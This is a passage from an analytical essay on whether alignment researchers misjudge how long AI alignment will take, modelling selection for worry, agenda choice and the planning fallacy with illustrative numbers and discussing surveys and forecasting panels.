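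Somebody had already found a way to measure each of those faults, so the agents could tell when a method was working. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested a different skill, deciding which research is worth doing. It gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. A model guessing at random on 92 pairs would do that well about one time in thirty. Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, and found no improvement. Two scored about as well as guessing and one scored worse.

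Small differences in judgment add up when there are many ideas to choose from. If agents write eight proposals and a judge picks one through three knockout rounds, a judge who is right 77% of the time in each matchup will choose the best proposal 46% of the time. A judge who is right 60% of the time will choose it 22% of the time, and flipping coins would pick it 12.5% of the time. More agents would produce more proposals and more rounds, so poor judgment would do more harm. Bowkis and colleagues have a similar worry, as they expect mistakes in automated alignment research to go unnoticed.

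AI labor could still bring the finishing date much closer without making the problem any smaller. Roger roughly estimates that 90,000 person-years of work remain, which would take 12.6 years if the field grows by 20% a year. If AI agents now added as much useful work as all the human researchers do, and their contribution doubled every year, the same work would take about five years. If redundant work by the agents doubled the total effort to 200,000 person-years, including the 10,000 already done, the job would take about six years. A forecast could therefore greatly underestimate the total effort and still predict a finishing date that is far too late.

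In that calculation, agents can do any part of the work. If 30% of the remaining work needs human judgment, a human workforce growing by 20% a year would need just over seven years to do that share, however many agents it had. If half the remaining work needs human judgment, it would need more than nine years.

| Share of remaining work that only people can do | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|
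| 10% | 3.5 years |
| 30% | 7.2 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years |
| All of it | 12.6 years |

Nobody has measured this share. The results on the ten faults suggest that it is well below 100%, and the TASTE results suggest that it isn't negligible. Its effect on a pessimist's estimate also depends on the reason for the estimate. Someone who expects alignment to take forty years because there is so much to do should shorten that estimate as AI takes on more of the work, but someone who expects it to take that long because researchers can't tell a good plan from a bad one has little reason to do so until AI gets better at telling them apart.

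## Whether a field selected for worry still underestimates its own task

Many people work on alignment because AI frightens them, and that fear may already have raised their estimates of the effort alignment will take. But they may still be too hopeful about their own plans.

### Worry about the problem and hope for the plan

"Optimism" about alignment can mean thinking that AI isn't very dangerous or expecting one's own research to go well. The planning fallacy requires only the second kind, so researchers who worry about AI could commit it as easily as those who don't.

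The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* accepts an estimate that only about 300 people do technical AI safety research full time, and warns that "we're in a lot of trouble" if AGI comes soon. But within a few lines it also calls the problem solvable, because researchers can do real experiments on it as models improve.

The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 and later renamed MIRI, was already writing in 2001 about how a superhuman AI could go wrong. Around the same time, it guessed that an AI it planned to build would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

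Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has the opposite combination of views. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah disagrees with the common view in AI safety that AI systems will probably end up with catastrophically wrong goals unless people make a massive effort. Yet he describes the practical work as very difficult. Google's Gemini model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and a change meant to make it safer can interfere with others in ways nobody anticipated. Someone who expects such side effects may allow more time for a safety fix than a more worried researcher who has never shipped one.

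People can also worry for reasons other than the amount of work. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, Shah gave a rough 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by pursuing goals of its own, even if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing more to prevent it. But if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, Shah would put the chance of doom at 70% or more. A sudden jump would leave people less time to correct mistakes, so expecting one could double or triple someone's worry without raising their estimate of the work.

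*"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, a 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI issues, has a similar limitation. In one question, respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than if civilization had put a huge effort into technical safety research. The survey's notes give ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years as an example of such an effort. That is two million researcher-years, twenty times Roger's rough total for alignment. A respondent could believe that a hundredth of that effort would prevent disaster and still think disaster very likely, because they doubt anyone will make it.

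### A model of who joins

Selection can inflate a field's estimates even if the people who consider joining are unbiased on average. Suppose everyone who looks at alignment forms an impression of how hard it is, and their errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. People join the field only if their impression is more than 0.5 too high. They don't know it is too high, and join because the problem looks alarming enough to work on.

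The average error among the people who join is

average error = φ(0.5) / (1 − Φ(0.5)) = 0.352 / 0.309 = 1.14

where φ is the height of the bell curve at a point and Φ is again the share below it. Members therefore overstate the difficulty by more than one standard deviation, although the whole group that considered joining had no bias.

If anyone whose impression is more than 1.5 too high decides the task is hopeless and leaves, about a fifth of the members go and the average error falls to 0.92. The error stays well above zero because the people who thought the problem was easy never joined.

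We can convert these errors into years by treating them as errors in the logarithm of the time needed. If one standard deviation is 0.7 on that scale (a factor of two), the field overstates the time by a factor of *e*^(0.7 × 1.14), or about 2.2. After the most pessimistic members leave, the factor is about 1.9. If alignment needed ten more years, the field's typical estimate would be 22 years before those members left and 19 afterwards.

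An overstatement that large can offset a typical overrun factor. Multiplying the 22 years by 1.5, the typical schedule factor for weapons, would give 33 years for a ten-year job. If the planning fallacy also lowered members' estimates by that factor, they would say about 15 years, which is still too long. Their estimates would be too short only if the planning fallacy lowered them by a factor of more than 2.2.

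All of these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured the size of the errors or the level of worry at which people join, and other choices give quite different results:

| Who is in the field | Average error | Factor on time | Log-spread of members' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who looked at the problem | 0 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Errors above −0.5 | 0.51 | 1.4 | 0.49 |
| Errors above 0.5 | 1.14 | 2.2 | 0.36 |
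| Errors between 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.92 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| The most worried tenth | 1.75 | 3.4 | 0.29 |

The last column matters for deciding how far to widen an estimate. Selection makes members agree with one another by removing those who would have disagreed. In the row with exits at both ends, a forecaster who measured uncertainty by the spread of opinion in the field would get a range less than a third as wide as it should be on a log scale.

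Two changes make the model more realistic, and both reduce the bias. First, people join because they are worried, and worry depends on deadlines and the conduct of AI companies as well as the amount of work. If worry has a correlation of only 0.5 with people's impressions of the difficulty, the factor falls from 2.2 to 1.5. Second, people learn things after joining. If half of a member's estimate rests on later evidence that selection hasn't distorted, that alone would also reduce the factor to 1.5. With both changes, it is 1.2.

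### Whether the worried know more

Shah told AI Impacts that he was optimistic relative to alignment researchers and perhaps pessimistic relative to the general public. Either selection for worry or expertise would produce that ordering. Alignment researchers may worry more than the public because they have studied the problem longer, just as structural engineers know more ways a bridge can fail.

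The model can't show which of these explanations is right, because the size of the selection effect depends on the true difficulty. In the calculation, people joined at a level of difficulty slightly above the truth. If alignment is instead so hard that the truth lies two standard deviations above that level, nearly everyone who looks at the problem will be alarmed enough to join, and the field will overstate the time by only about 4%. The correction for selection is therefore large if the optimists are right and almost disappears if the pessimists are, so nobody can choose its size without already having a view of how hard alignment is. Knowing what share of people become alarmed when they look closely would help, but there is no list of those who looked and decided not to join.

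People may also join at a fairly low level of worry. Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* described Shah's 90% as unusually high, and a reader replied that people might well join the field over a risk of only 10%. Shah fits that description. He chose alignment because he expected others to take the risk less seriously than they should. If many others joined for the same reason, the second row of the table is closer to the truth than the third, and the field overstates the time by a factor of 1.4 or less.

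The reader also complained that Bergal had offered no evidence about what most safety researchers thought. Newcomers who hear that everyone respected in the field expects disaster may adopt that view and pass it on, so the next newcomers hear it from even more people. Bergal answered that the claim was an impression from conversations, mostly with worried people in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the same discussion, Shah guessed that the median risk estimate at MIRI was around 50%, while 5% would have counted as pessimistic at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. If that guess was right, estimates differed about tenfold between two organizations that both existed partly because of concern about AI, and "the field" may be several groups that attracted different people.

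Shah also warned readers not to take the 90% too seriously, since on another day it might have been 80% or 95%. The implied risk would then have been 20% or 5%, which is double or half the 10% implied by the original figure. The model also assumes an error of a factor of two, but in the time needed rather than the risk.

### Choosing an agenda

People who stay in alignment research usually have to believe that they could help. Someone who becomes certain of failure has little reason to keep running experiments, although a few such people turn to campaigning and keep publishing estimates. But researchers can believe the work could succeed while thinking it probably won't, so this requirement alone removes only the most extreme pessimists.

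Researchers choose an agenda as well as a field, and they probably choose one that looks promising to them. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal 2020) quotes the alignment researcher Adam Gleave, who says that ideally everyone would agree on how promising each area was and then divide the areas up. But he says it is "very hard psychologically" to work on something one considers unpromising just because too few others are doing it, and that people do better if they believe they are working on the best thing.

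The second choice biases estimates in the opposite direction from the first. Suppose a new researcher compares five agendas that would all take equally long, misjudges each by an independent error, again with a standard deviation of 0.7 on the log scale, and picks the one that looks quickest. The lowest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard deviations below zero, so the researcher expects the chosen agenda to take about 44% of its true time. The agenda therefore takes nearly 2.3 times as long as expected, because of the same winner's curse that affects a laboratory choosing between plans.

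If the researcher also joined because of an inflated impression of the whole problem, the two errors multiply. The inflation by a factor of 2.2 and the reduction to 44% almost exactly cancel, leaving a nearly unbiased estimate for the researcher's own agenda. The researcher rejected the other four agendas because they looked slower than they were, and the general inflation applies to them too. On average, the researcher thinks they will take 2.7 times as long as they really would.

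People in such a field would think well of their own agenda and poorly of most others. They would be roughly right about their own and much too pessimistic about the rest. If they then forecast from their plans, as the thesis students did, their estimates for their own agendas would again be too low. Whether the two biases cancel depends on the numbers chosen. With only two agendas to compare, the winner's curse would shorten the estimate by about a third instead of more than half, and selection for worry would leave it too high.

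### Inside and outside the laboratories

AI companies attract and keep a different group, because people who are pessimistic enough about alignment tend not to take jobs building more capable AI, or to leave them. If a company in the model keeps only people whose errors are below 0.5, its staff will understate the difficulty by 0.51 standard deviations on average and expect the work to take 70% of its true time.

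Independent critics who became critics because their errors were above 0.5 will overstate the time by a factor of 2.2. Their typical estimate will be more than three times the company's, even though both groups started from evidence of the same quality and nobody lied. This gap can arise without the motives an outsider might suspect, which are that the company is chasing money and the critics are chasing attention, though both may be true.

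A company's safety team may face both filters. Its members are worried enough to want to work on safety, but not so worried that they refuse to work for the company. If those limits lie at −0.5 and 0.5, the errors balance and the team has no bias, though real limits are unlikely to be so symmetrical. Still, a safety team may be better placed to judge the size of the problem than its colleagues or its critics. That ignores incentives, which push the team's published estimates down.

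Members of such a team also see how the technology develops. Transformer quotes Jan Leike, of Anthropic, arguing that developers can improve safeguards step by step along with the models, because progress has come in many small releases. It reports that fewer people now think alignment must be solved on the first attempt. Either people who joined because they expected that have changed their minds, or less worried people have arrived, so the field's worry isn't fixed at the level that first drew people in.

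### What alignment researchers believe

The most detailed evidence about the field's mood comes from Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024). In the spring of 2024 they surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on the forum LessWrong. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and guessed how the community as a whole would rate the same statements.

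The researchers generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. They were relatively unenthusiastic about getting AI to solve alignment, the approach behind OpenAI's abandoned four-year plan.

Respondents also scored significantly higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions. Selection for worry could explain this, but so could age, since most respondents were under 30 and younger people tend to score higher on neuroticism. Berg and colleagues, who describe the study as exploratory, could predict respondents' opinions about alignment from their personality and moral values better than chance, which suggests that temperament has some influence on these opinions.

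In other answers, respondents were more optimistic about making significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. They also wrongly thought that most of their colleagues expected AGI within five years. A researcher who adjusted toward the supposed consensus would therefore move toward a gloomier view than the real one. Bergal's reader feared this kind of cascade, though the survey doesn't show that anyone made such an adjustment.

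About 22 respondents (18%) helped lead an alignment organization, and some of them were extremely optimistic by temperament, agreeing with statements such as having a "glass-half-full" mentality. The sample is small, and the questions weren't about alignment. But leaders write funding proposals and set deadlines. If the most optimistic people in a worried field set its schedules, the field's average level of worry is a poor guide to whether those schedules are realistic.

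Berg and colleagues did not ask respondents when they expected to finish their own projects, so the survey can't show whether respondents commit the planning fallacy. Pessimism about the field combined with hope about progress is consistent with the fallacy, but also with a realistic belief that researchers will achieve a lot and still fall short.

### Safety researchers, AI experts and forecasters

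Experts' estimates of the danger differ widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of catastrophe with the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, that the chance is effectively zero. To find the reasons for such disagreements, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI in a project called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

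The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so a random sample of experts and forecasters would probably have differed by less. Even so, one figure is 167 times the other, which looks far too large for the selection model to explain. But a small difference in estimated effort can produce a huge difference in the chance of disaster. Suppose that catastrophe happens if and only if alignment misses its deadline, and that both groups have lognormal forecasts with a log-spread of 0.5. A 20% chance of missing the deadline puts it 0.84 standard deviations above the median, and a 0.12% chance puts it 3.04 above. The ratio between the two medians is then

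ratio = exp(0.5 × (3.04 − 0.84)) = 3.0

The concerned experts would need to expect the work to take only three times as long as the skeptics do. In the model, selection alone produced a gap of that size between critics and company staff. But if both forecasts had a log-spread of 1.5, the medians would have to differ by a factor of 27, and other causes would have to explain much of that gap. Neither group arrived at its figure this way, and many skeptics doubt that very powerful AI will come soon, which is a separate question from how hard it is to align.

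General surveys of AI researchers avoid recruiting people for their interest in safety, but worried researchers can still be more likely to take part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its 2023 survey, nearly everyone who took part answered the questions that mentioned human extinction (97% for one type of question and 95% for the other), so the results weren't skewed much by less worried participants skipping those questions. Worried researchers could still have been more likely to open the survey. If they were three times as likely to respond as other researchers, they could make up 40% of respondents but only 18% of those invited. A threefold difference is probably too large for a general survey about AI progress, but a forum post asking alignment researchers about alignment could easily attract a distorted sample.

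Superforecasters are also subject to a selection effect. One who became very frightened of AI might leave general forecasting for a job in AI safety, and would then appear in these comparisons as a concerned expert. This would make the groups' views diverge even if everyone judged evidence equally well.

Past accuracy hasn't settled whether to trust experts or superforecasters more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, who made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that could be scored by mid-2025. On AI progress, Todd found that superforecasters had been further off than the experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right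 and wrong* leaves open whether people who are accurate over a few years hold different views about long-term risks. The questions that come due in 2030 should help to answer that.

The newest comparisons come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute plans to survey regularly for three years. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel's members as leading AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, so the panel doesn't depend on worried people coming forward. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the eighth round, held in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have more impact than they had expected the previous summer. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the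 ninth round, which ended in June, both groups thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050.

The panelists were not recruited for being afraid of AI, yet they now expect serious harm from it, which makes it harder to dismiss the safety field's worry as purely a selection effect. But a major harmful event could fall far short of extinction, and the panelists may have been thinking of misuse as much as misalignment. Their forecasts also don't cover how many years or researchers alignment will take, so they don't show whether the field overstates or understates its own task.

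### Scoring researchers on their own projects

Alignment researchers could test their own estimates by writing down, at the start of a project, the date by which they think they have an even chance of reaching a specific result. Someone else would later record when they reached it. In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, Raemon points out that putting a research plan into a form one could bet on takes effort, and guesses that most people don't do it.

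The test wouldn't need many projects. If the natural logarithms of the overrun factors have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average over 25 independent projects has a standard error of 0.1. A typical overrun of 1.5 has a logarithm of 0.41, four standard errors from zero, so it would be easy to detect. Establishing an overrun of 1.2 to most researchers' satisfaction would take about a hundred projects. The organizers would also have to count abandoned projects as unfinished.

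AI tools complicate the results because a team with an overoptimistic plan might still finish early if the tools get much better halfway through the project. Asking a colleague in the field to predict the same project's finish date would solve this, because faster tools affect both predictions equally. If worry makes alignment researchers pessimistic about everything, both predicted dates should be too late. If worry doesn't affect their planning, the colleague should predict a later date than the team, and the team should usually miss its own. Under the agenda model, the gap between the two dates should be especially large if the colleague considered joining the project and decided against it.

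These scores would show how much to raise researchers' estimates for their own projects, but not whether the field exaggerates the difficulty of alignment as a whole, since a team can finish every paper on time without getting any closer to a solution. To test that, forecasters would need to agree on when the problem counts as solved. *Safety timelines* proposes asking a panel of 15 experts whether an AI released within the next five years would be safe as long as nobody deliberately misused it. The answer would depend on who sat on the panel. The worry that led alignment researchers into the field might also make them set the bar too high, and experts from AI companies might set it too low.

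A better test of selection would compare people who chose alignment with people who ended up in it by accident, such as engineers whose employer moved them to a safety team. Both groups would predict when the field will reach nearer milestones, for example a reliable way to detect deception in a particular kind of model. They should do this before working together, since colleagues soon come to share opinions. If the dates from those who chose alignment proved too late and the other group's dates about right, forecasters could replace the invented 2.2 with a measured correction for selection.
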